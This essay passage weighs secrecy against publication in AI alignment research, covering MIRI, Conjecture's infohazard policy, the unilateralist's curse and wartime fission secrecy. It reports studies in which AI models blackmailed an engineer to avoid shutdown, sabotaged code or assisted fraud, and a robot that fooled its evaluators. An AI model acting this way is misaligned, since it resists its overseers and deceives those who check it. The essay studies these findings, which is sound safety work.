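In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

MIRI never returned to research on that scale. A commenter in *What is MIRI currently doing?* said it had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. When MIRI turned to policy work, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what alignment required. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* said that it would continue to support some technical research, but by late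 2025 this was a small amount of in-house work, so MIRI had few alignment results left to keep private. The employee who answered the donor said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. He didn't blame secrecy, but it could have contributed to the first or third, since outside critics might have suggested a better approach or noticed a flaw. He also thought the work had gone too slowly for the time left before AGI. That is disappointing after a forecast that secrecy would speed it up, but nobody knows how fast it would have gone in public.

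MIRI's Agent Foundations team offers a rough comparison, because it published more of its work. According to *MIRI updates*, the team left in mid-2024 because Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. The employee quoted above considers the team a clear success and thinks its ideas became foundational to discussions of agency. So the more public research found readers, but MIRI's leaders gave up on it for much the same reason as the private project. This suggests that secrecy wasn't the main problem, but the evidence is weak because the two groups worked on different questions and Soares and Yudkowsky judged both.

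A closed group can also discover its own mistakes. During the pandemic, many MIRI researchers lived and worked together in the countryside, and MIRI reported that they got feedback sooner and changed direction more often. Their biggest change was to move away from the private project, more than three years after it began. Outsiders might have persuaded them to do so earlier, but might also have dismissed an unfinished idea that was worth the time.

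### Errors that too few people can find

If each reader of a result has an independent chance q of noticing an error in it, the chance that n readers all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each reader has a 5% chance of noticing an error, ten colleagues will all miss it about 60% of the time, while 100 readers will all miss it less than 1% of the time. The same formula gives the chance that a group of people will all keep a secret, so adding readers makes it more likely both that someone finds the error and that someone leaks the secret. In practice, most readers don't check anything, and readers who share an assumption tend to miss the same errors.

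The comments on *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) show what criticism MIRI could still get. Charlie Steiner doubted that any alternative to neural networks could classify pictures of cats without being complicated. He suggested that a design might hide the complexity in reusable parts, each small enough for a person to think about. But he hadn't seen MIRI's design, so he couldn't say whether MIRI had already dealt with the problem. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that treating them together caused needless confusion. He could raise this objection because Soares had published the general reasoning behind the research.

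Public research can also go without outside scrutiny. Transformer describes a paper warning that research on scheming by AI systems could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago. The paper treats the risk of scheming as serious, but notes that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers claiming to find such behaviour, and that people who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into what a model does. Anyone could make this criticism because the papers were public, but academics may not bother to. David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most of them thought alignment was "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

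Formal review isn't always much help. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT. A quick argument on a forum may catch some errors sooner, but a result kept private gets neither formal review nor forum criticism.

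Companies can also mislead readers by publishing selectively. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed the company's papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. A former researcher there said claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. Outsiders can check what OpenAI publishes, but if this account is right, even careful readers of accurate papers will get too favourable an impression.

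### Doing the same work twice

One commenter on Bensinger's post was planning a dissertation on how to limit what AI agents do. He understood why MIRI wanted secrecy, but said it would be frustrating to spend his time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. The frequency of such duplication is hard to measure because only someone who knows about both projects can see the overlap.

Some duplication is useful. Another commenter recalled that NASA has had three independent teams write the same software, and then let the three programs vote. If each program gives a wrong answer 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

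3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. The commenter thought several alignment teams might catch one another's fatal flaws in the same way. But NASA's method works because the system compares the three answers. If two alignment groups solve the same problem in secret, the field pays for a second opinion and never gets it.

Secrecy also hides what didn't work. In its 2020 announcement, MIRI described the failed project only in general terms. Others looking for an alternative to gradient descent could learn that MIRI's attempt had failed, but not which designs to avoid. When the Agent Foundations team left in 2024, a reader asked for a postmortem on its work. The private project needs a postmortem more than that team's work does, because outsiders can't read the papers and judge for themselves.

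Publishing doesn't prevent duplication if people don't read each other's work. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field that studies how computers handle language, complain to Transformer that the many newcomers to interpretability don't engage much with the main academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Those methods were already public, so this duplication comes more from insularity than from secrecy.

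### Newcomers without a public record

Donald Hobson, another commenter on Bensinger's post, expected many of the eventual breakthroughs to come from people who hadn't yet entered the field. A student who reads MIRI's work can find out whether she is suited to it, and if MIRI hires her five years later she will already have been thinking about the right problems. Hobson suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it understood a subject well enough to be confident they were safe to publish.

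Secrecy also affects people after they are hired. Someone who spends three years on a private project can get a reference from her colleagues, but has nothing to show an employer who doesn't know those colleagues. This matters in a field that relies so much on personal trust. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for his research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. To join the Alignment Forum, authors must first earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on the related site LessWrong. The Forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

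A long list of publications doesn't guarantee a job either. Abram Demski co-wrote much of the Agent Foundations team's best-known public work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) says he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet got a grant. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that ended in the team's closure, and then on applications. His theory was public, but a funder still had to believe it would be useful.

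### When only the application stays private

A theorist who publishes her theorem about prediction errors but not her ImageNet test avoids many of these problems. Other people can check and extend the proof, and she can list it on a job application. But nobody else can check the test. Suppose all her unfamiliar photographs happened to be smaller files than the familiar ones, and her detector had only learned to recognise small files. An outsider might spot this in an afternoon. If she shows no one, she may spend years withholding a result she thinks is dangerous without learning that it is wrong.

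Other researchers may also unknowingly repeat her test. If the test failed, she can say so at little risk and save them the work. But she can't do this routinely, because once readers expect her to report failures, they will take her silence about a promising theorem as a sign of success.

How much secrecy harms a researcher's career depends on whom she knows, because she can explain her theory's application in confidence only to people who already trust her. Wentworth's rule is safest for people with little name recognition, who would also benefit most from a striking demonstration.

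Soares's experience suggests that readers need to know at least what a theory is for. In 2018 he wrote that he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why it did the research. He took this as another sign that readers would lose little if MIRI withheld more. But he also admitted that his own academic papers did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about and how the results helped. His readers could check the mathematics themselves. A paragraph on its purpose might have prevented some of the misunderstandings, and would have revealed much less than an algorithm or a demonstration.

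## Harms other than faster AI

So far, the main reason for withholding a theory's applications has been that they might bring powerful AI sooner, but publishing them can also do other kinds of harm. A government could use an alignment method to make chatbots repeat its propaganda, or a company could mistake a partial solution for a complete one. AI systems also learn from what researchers publish about them, including how AI might misbehave and which tests are meant to detect it.

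### Whose intentions?

An aligned system does what its developers or users intend, which is good only if they intend something good. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, ICML 2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. The paper warns of censorship, where a model withholds information, and manipulation, where it distorts facts or slants its answers.

Every alignment method suppresses or changes some outputs, so a definition of misuse has to distinguish it from ordinary use. One definition counts a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see it nor object. The main concern is governments and the companies that train large models, because both can affect millions of people at once.

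The table summarises how they map alignment methods to misuses, with a reported case of each.

| Stage | Usual purpose | Misuse | Reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the text for pretraining | Remove private, unsafe or low-quality material | Keep the model from learning certain facts or opinions | Chinese companies filter training text with lists of politically sensitive keywords |
| Training on preferences or written guidelines | Make the model helpful and harmless | Teach it to favour one ideology and refuse to discuss others | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them political |
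| Adding instructions and filters to a finished model | Set the model's role and block dangerous answers | Slant its answers or block criticism | Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began promoting some of his political views, apparently after changes to its hidden instructions |

Censoring a model earlier in its development takes more resources but is more thorough. Training a new model on filtered text takes enormous resources, but the model can't repeat a fact left out of its training unless someone supplies it later. A company can change a model's hidden instructions almost instantly, but the underlying model retains everything from its training. Filtering can also affect other people's models. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text.

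These cases are good evidence that governments and companies already control models in this way, but weaker evidence that alignment research made it possible. Censors used keyword lists long before anyone worked on alignment, and a hidden instruction is only a piece of text. Alignment research contributed much more to preference training, but companies would probably want that training for their products anyway.

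Grok also shows that imperfect control can hinder a manipulator. Some of the changes to its instructions led it to praise Hitler, which was bad publicity for its owner. With better alignment methods, an owner could promote his opinions without such obvious side effects, and users would be less likely to notice.

An AI system's principal is whoever it is aligned with, usually its developer. If the principal wants to do harm, better alignment makes the system more useful for that purpose. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the bad principal problem. Better alignment also makes accidents less likely, so the principal has less reason to hesitate. A totalitarian government, for example, might trust an aligned system with mass surveillance when it wouldn't trust an erratic one.

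Alignment reduces misuse when the developer means well and only a customer wants to do harm, because a chatbot aligned with its developer is more likely to refuse a customer who asks for help with a bioweapon. This is one reason Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They also expect alignment to matter more as systems act with less supervision.

Withholding applications would do little to stop a bad principal. Governments and large companies can hire people to work out how to apply a theory, and AI agents can increasingly help them. The methods in the table are already standard. A theorist might make a difference by withholding a much more precise method, such as one that changes a single opinion of a model and leaves no other trace. Demonstrating such a method would show censors that it works, but it would also help outsiders recognize its use.

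Ball and Hackemann want companies to disclose how they align their models, at least to independent auditors. Auditors may get no cooperation where the government is the censor, so Ball and Hackemann also want tests for censorship and political bias that anyone can run from outside the company. They favour competition among many models, because knowing that a model is slanted doesn't help much if there is no alternative. They add that users should learn to recognise manipulation.

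They also ask alignment researchers to discuss misuse honestly in their papers. Many conferences already require a statement about a paper's effects on society, but a study of the statements submitted to NeurIPS in 2020 found that most were superficial and emphasised the benefits. An honest statement about misuse is itself a link, since it names a use for the research, and Bostrom might call it an attention hazard. The risk seems small for censorship, because a government that already censors the internet can think of censoring chatbots without reading a conference paper.

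Guest and colleagues would deal with bad principals mostly by keeping powerful systems away from them. Governments could license developers and control access to large computing clusters, and companies could protect their trained models from theft. These measures would work just as well if every alignment paper explained its applications.

### Partial solutions

In one forum discussion, a researcher imagined an alignment method that solves a large part of the problem and doesn't help capabilities. Under the ratio rule, researchers should publish it. But the researcher expected some well-funded organisations to conclude, wrongly, that the method was all they needed. It might, for example, specify the right goal for a system but do nothing to stop the system from only pretending to pursue that goal during training. If powerful AI was likely to arrive before anyone solved the rest of the problem,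 it might be better to hide the method, or at first show it to only five or 20 people.

Another participant replied that an author can publish a method along with its flaws. The first researcher doubted this would help if readers didn't believe the remaining problem was real. The other participant also thought companies would probably build powerful AI whether or not they had a solution, in which case a flawed one wouldn't change their decision. The first researcher largely accepted this but still worried about companies that think they will need a full solution eventually, though not yet.

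Guest and colleagues describe several ways alignment work can create a false sense of security. A system may look aligned when it isn't. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people evaluating it. A method may also work on present systems but fail on stronger ones, and companies may choose safety work for the impression it makes.

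They suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use RLHF to fix its Bing chatbot in 2023. Bing's strange behaviour made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. If Microsoft had hidden the behaviour with a technique that might fail on stronger systems, fewer people would have seen a reason to worry. This is a guess about public opinion, and it would be a poor argument for leaving a dangerous system unfixed.

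A partial solution can even do harm when everyone understands its limits. Suppose a company gains g by releasing a system and loses ℓ if the system causes a catastrophe, while society as a whole gains G and loses L. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, the company benefits on average from releasing the system when

p < g/ℓ

and society benefits when

p < G/L

Let g be 10, ℓ 100, G 20 and L 1,000. The company will release the system if the risk is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%. At a risk of 15%, the company keeps the system to itself. If a new alignment method cuts the risk to 5%, the company releases it, and the average result for society is

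20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −30

Guest and colleagues call this range of risks a dangerous valley. A better method that cut the risk to 1% would bring society past this range, with an average gain of 10.

But if the company would have released the system even at 15%, society's average loss would have been 130 without the new method, so publishing the method reduces that loss by 100. The case for withholding the method therefore depends on whether companies would wait without it. Guest and colleagues would rather change the company's decision directly, for instance by letting regulators block a release that is too risky for society.

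Withholding a demonstration is more likely to prevent false reassurance than misuse, because few companies would release a system because of a theorem alone. But it would also deprive them of a method that might help. It is often better to publish the demonstration along with the method's failures. Suppose a theorist's detector flags unfamiliar photographs in tests on ImageNet but misses an AI system that is deliberately acting normally. If she publishes only the ImageNet results, they might reassure a company. Adding an experiment in which the detector fails would make the problem harder to dismiss than a written warning would. If she publishes neither experiment, the company may run only the ImageNet test and be falsely reassured anyway.

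### Tests that companies can train for

Hobbhahn and Chan worried that if researchers publish good tests for deception, companies will train their models to pass them. A model might then avoid the kinds of deception that researchers had thought of but still be capable of others. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended keeping some safety tests in reserve.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described simulations in which AI models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. Anthropic released its methods so that others could build on them. In the best-known simulation, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

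Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that training models on situations very like a blackmail test could greatly reduce blackmail, but didn't improve results on a separate assessment that Anthropic had kept out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such situations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

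In one set of experiments, Anthropic trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations, very different from the test, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI advises them. The model trained on these conversations also did better on the separate assessment.

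Anthropic wrote the blackmail test, so hiding it from outsiders wouldn't have prevented this. The company noticed the problem because it had a second assessment that it didn't train on. It now reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, but says its audits can't rule out Claude ever choosing to take catastrophic action. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes four other failures in leading companies' models that blackmail scores alone wouldn't have revealed, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

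A test loses much of its value if a company can train its models on every question. Withholding most of the questions works fairly well, because an author can still publish the theory, the results and a few samples. Outsiders then have to trust that the hidden questions are fair, unless an independent group can check them.

### Alignment writing as training data

AI systems can train on everything a theorist posts, so Wentworth's assumption that nobody cares about such posts does not hold for these systems. One commenter expected this training to do more good than harm by making the systems better at alignment research, but warned that it could also help them understand how to deceive people.

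Wentworth thought the effect would be very small, even if developers could easily leave such posts out of training data. He argued that a system capable of taking over the world could think of the ideas itself, and that a little training text wouldn't dissuade one that strongly wanted to take over. Another participant noted that the benefit applies only to systems that people use for alignment research.

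Wentworth's second argument concerns a system that already has bad goals, but training text might also affect which tendencies a system acquires. If a language model has learned from many stories about scheming AI and is then told that it is an AI, it might predict that it should scheme too. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on about 550 billion tokens.

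One model learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers replaced most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines, with other text. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents. One model's documents described AI systems choosing misaligned actions in high-stakes situations, while the other's described them choosing aligned actions.

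The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training.

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
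|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of misaligned AI had a small effect on questions the stories covered and no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so even the highest score shows hardly any preference for misbehaviour. After all four models had the same further training to make them helpful and safe, the one trained on the misaligned stories did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Some other ways of adding the stories did cause a lasting increase in misalignment, so it may matter when they are added.

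Stories of aligned AI had a much larger and lasting effect. After the further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It scored about four percentage points lower on average on ordinary tests of ability. An earlier forum summary of the study, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, adds that later training on harmless material partly undid the safety training, and the models moved back towards their earlier rates of choosing the misaligned option.

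These results don't show how much harm alignment papers do as training data. The filter removed news, fiction and technical writing about AI together, so any of them could explain the improvement. The added documents totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, as much as 550,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. One theorist's work is tiny by comparison, which supports Wentworth's view about individual authors, but not necessarily about all writing on AI risk. The models were also small, and the researchers trained each kind only once and tested it with multiple-choice questions.

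Anthropic found a similar benefit in its own models. Training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic says that other language models wrote these documents, which resembled ordinary pretraining text, and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers blaming the original blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That is plausible, but *Teaching Claude why* concludes more cautiously that the behaviour was largely due to the pretrained model and to later training that failed to discourage it. This leaves open which texts were responsible.

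Withholding the applications of most theory would hardly affect what AI systems learn, because neither a theorem about prediction errors nor a sentence saying that it might help a classifier contains a story about an AI. A demonstration in which a model lies to its developers does contain such a story. But Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing discussion of AI, and many of their examples describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. Developers can add such text regardless of what theorists publish.

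There is a better case for withholding details of how developers test and monitor their models. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter out some of this material, and Hobbhahn and Chan expected that no filter would catch everything. An author who leaves these details out of a public paper doesn't have to rely on every developer's filter.

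## How publication rules could be set and kept

An author who keeps sensitive details out of a public paper still has to decide who else may see them and for how long. A rule set in advance would help, because she may be tired, proud of the result or in need of publications when she decides.

### Choosing an audience

Hobbhahn and Chan rank four ways to publish by how much effort they take and how many people they reach. A private document reaches the fewest people, a small trusted group who keep it confidential. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum reaches more, and these sites probably have a higher proportion of readers who care about alignment than any other public venue. A preprint server reaches academics, who usually don't count a blog post as research, however good it is. A paper at a major conference has the widest and most mixed readership, and most of those readers care more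 about capabilities than alignment.

They recommend sharing work with high potential to advance capabilities only with a small number of trusted people and organisations at first, and sharing work with little such potential with everyone. They reason that most of a project's direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. An author who shares her work only privately may therefore lose less than she expects, though she gives up academic credit and the chance to attract newcomers.

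A researcher can't fully control how far a public post spreads. Neel Nanda's work on grokking (where a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples) spread widely among academics when a Twitter thread about it went viral.

### Conjecture's three levels

Ranking audiences leaves open who gets to choose among them. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) settles this for a whole company. It covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. This exclusion partly answers the complaint that people call facts hazardous just to hide them.

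The policy has three levels. Only people named on a written list may have secret information. Private information is for a group, such as Conjecture and one other organisation, and the group need not be precisely defined. Anyone may have public information. Staff can ask to start any project as secret, and the company's coordinator, Connor Leahy, has to justify refusing. A project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret.

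Relaxing these restrictions takes more agreement than imposing them. A project can move from secret to private only if every member and the coordinator agree. It can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth as the outsiders.

At Conjecture, staff on a secret project may tell colleagues that they are working on one but nothing else about it, because each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. They discuss the project aloud rather than in writing when they can. Anyone who leaks deliberately, including a senior leader, loses their job. Other organisations trusted with Conjecture's secrets risk only their reputation if they leak them, which Conjecture thought was enough in such a small field.

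One reader called this a process document because it explains who decides but offers little help in deciding. It lists only five examples of dangerous leaks. Three are code, techniques and specific theories that let people train networks faster. The other two are revealing that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, a published technique for that purpose. These two resemble Bostrom's attention hazard, because they draw attention to a technique that is already public.

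### Testing first, or telling an institute

Wentworth's temporary secrecy, which lasts only while a researcher tests her idea, needs fewer procedures. He didn't suggest a deadline, so an author who is busy or nervous could leave the test unfinished for years. Conjecture planned to review its policy and its lists of secret projects every quarter, and an author working alone could do something similar by agreeing on a review date with a colleague. People are also more likely to keep a secret for a month than for ten years.

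Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share some dual-use findings only with people who are building safeguards for powerful AI systems. In 2023, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had expressed some intention to arrange such exchanges. Guest and colleagues concede that limiting access goes against scientific norms of openness and would make a finding harder to check and build on. They expect it to be the wrong choice in many cases.

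Many of the people building safeguards work for the companies building the systems, so a safety team that receives a method in confidence may work alongside a team that would like to use it for something else. An institute could reduce this risk by keeping the method, applying it to a company's model, and giving the company only the results. This would be a problem if the company needed the method every day.

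### Recognising unfamiliar inputs under each rule

Suppose the method for recognising unfamiliar inputs were new and its author had three results: a theorem about prediction errors, a test in which a classifier flags strange photographs from ImageNet, and an experiment in which a system learns much faster when the same measure is used as a bonus for exploration. (The exploration use has actually been public since 2018, so there is little left to hide.) The table applies each rule to the three results.

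| Rule | Theorem | ImageNet test | Faster learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the audience by risk | Conference | Forum or conference | Private document |
| Conjecture's levels | Secret at first | Secret at first | Secret, perhaps for good |
| Secrecy during testing | Public | Private until she knows how well it works | Private |
| Share with people building safeguards | Public | Public | Those people only |

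Hobbhahn and Chan's view that detection techniques carry fairly little risk fits the ImageNet test but not the experiment on learning. Guest and colleagues also list anomaly detection among the kinds of work that may reduce risk a lot relative to how much they increase usefulness. However, they use the term for noticing when an AI system behaves in a new way, not when its input is new.

Conjecture's policy is the strictest because its list of presumed hazards includes theories that lead to faster training. But the policy would apply to the theorem only if somebody at the company had thought of using the theorem for exploration. If nobody had, all four rules would let the author publish the theorem and the ImageNet test, perhaps after a short delay, and she could learn about the other use from somebody else's paper. It would help to ask a trusted colleague who works on capabilities-related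 problems to spend an afternoon looking for other uses before she chooses a rule.

### One optimist is enough

Rules that leave the decision to each author have a problem even if all the authors are careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can act alone and everyone wants what is best for the world. Suppose ten people have the same harmful idea, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

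1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Each person is right 95% of the time, but the idea gets out 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their general model, publishing has a true value V, which is negative if it does harm, and each of N people estimates V with a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful idea is

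1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The hydrogen bomb may be a real case that fits the model. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm.

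The simplest remedy is for people to discuss the idea before anyone acts. But they may not know who else has it, and telling people about a dangerous idea may be what they are trying to avoid.

An author can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. Before publishing, she assumes that everyone else who has the idea has decided against it, and asks whether she would still trust her own estimate. In one version of the model, if only one person has the idea, she should publish if her estimate of its value is above zero. If two people have it, each should publish only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four have it, only if it is above 1. In practice, she would have to guess how many people have the idea, and she couldn't measure its value this precisely.

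A third remedy is for a researcher to let the group decide even if she disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow an existing institution or take a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person could imagine how it would go and follow that result. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards publishing, because the decision would no longer belong to whoever was most optimistic. In the example of ten people, the chance that at least six of them would mistakenly vote to publish is about three in a million. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is often untrue of people who read the same forums.

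### A vote at Columbia

Physicists tried something like this before the Second World War, as Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*. In March 1939, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and others at Columbia University found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons might split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted that the majority was against him and arranged to ask the journal *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

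Szilard and his friends soon learned that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had no part in the vote, had published the same finding. They still hoped to keep later results secret. They proposed that laboratories send papers to journals as usual, so that authors could prove who was first. The journals would delay printing the papers, and cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would receive copies. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

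Joliot's group declined. Its members had little sympathy with secrecy, and they expected that if they held back, others would publish first and they would find it harder to get money for nuclear power research. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and this doubt was part of why the plan failed. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or another leading scientist would have seemed more plausible to them.

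### When one person can say no

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, that one person can wrongly block a useful result. If ten people must all agree, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as cases of the unilateralist's curse. Conjecture requires every member of a project to agree, which makes harmful leaks less likely but also makes it easier for one pessimist to hold back useful work. One reader of the policy also objected that consensus would be too slow for an organisation that needs to get things done. Under a majority vote, neither the most optimistic nor the most pessimistic member decides alone.

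People who defy their peers sometimes do a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They note that we may remember such successes better than the failures, but accept that deferring to the group could make things worse where people already hesitate too much to act alone. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought LessWrong rewards caution about capabilities more than is reasonable. If so, an alignment researcher who defers to other forum users may add to an existing bias against publishing, whereas an academic who needs publications is probably biased towards it.

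Wentworth argues that the curse doesn't matter much for secrecy because it applies only to ideas many people have, and those can't realistically stay secret for long. This is convincing if ten strangers each thought of the idea, because an eleventh probably soon will, but less so if ten colleagues heard it from one person. In that case, outsiders might not find the idea for years unless one optimistic colleague published it.

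In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) reject the argument that publishing does no harm because another group would soon publish the same result. If every group reasons this way, they all publish. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is a good basis for a rule set by a conference or a network of organisations. An author whose decision won't affect anyone else's has less reason to decide this way, since withholding her paper may delay the result by only a few months.

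*Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes a norm against passing on information that others consider dangerous to spread, even if you consider it harmless. The norm exempts things you learned independently. The post warns that this exception is easy to misuse by accident, because a secret you were told may steer your research until you rediscover it and believe the idea was your own.

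### When the journals went quiet

American physicists finally stopped publishing much about fission in 1940, withholding the applications after they had published much of the theory. By then the journals had reported that neutrons can split uranium, that each split releases two or three more neutrons, and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that splits. According to Weart, the unpublished discoveries that spring included how to use carbon in a reactor, how a reactor could make plutonium, and how to isolate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

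Withholding a measurement probably hindered Germany's work on reactors. Fermi's group had found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work in a reactor. Fermi was furious at the suggestion that he keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, decided against publishing it. A German measurement wrongly suggested that graphite would not work, and German researchers gave up on it. Fermi's figure might have led them to check their own result.

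But Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, noticed while serving in the armed forces that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He inferred that the work had become secret because it was leading to a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography, adds that Flerov left the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. His letter was therefore not the only evidence of the project, and it isn't clear that Stalin read it.

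A wartime report in TIME described voluntary censorship of American scientific journals and said that *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice because there was too little new research that wasn't secret. If alignment researchers publish freely until they find something important, and then stop, attentive outsiders will know where to look. Withholding some ordinary results from the start would make the silence less informative. This is an advantage of Conjecture's policy, which tries to hide even the number of secret projects.

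A commenter on Wentworth's post passed on the more comical idea of continuing to publish under the same names while gradually reducing the useful content to zero. This might fool a rival, but it would also waste the time of honest researchers who read the papers.

### Bird flu and software flaws

In 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers and health officials would still need those details, for example to recognise a dangerous mutation in a wild virus, but nobody had a ready way to share them only with those people. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed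 its recommendation, with a divided vote on Fouchier's. Both papers came out within three months.

After the work was finished, the people who wanted to withhold the methods had to invent a system for sharing them. Before anyone sends it a sensitive finding, an AI institute that hopes to pass such findings on should decide who may receive them, how it will check recipients, and what happens if the findings leak.

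People who find flaws in software have a more settled custom. They usually tell the software's maker first and publish after it has had time to prepare a fix. This often takes only a few weeks, and the finder can threaten to publish if the maker does nothing. So a good delay gives somebody time to do something specific. Keeping an alignment result secret for six months is more useful if somebody uses the time to test its effect on capabilities than if the author is just waiting to feel more confident.

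### Where the comparison with software fails

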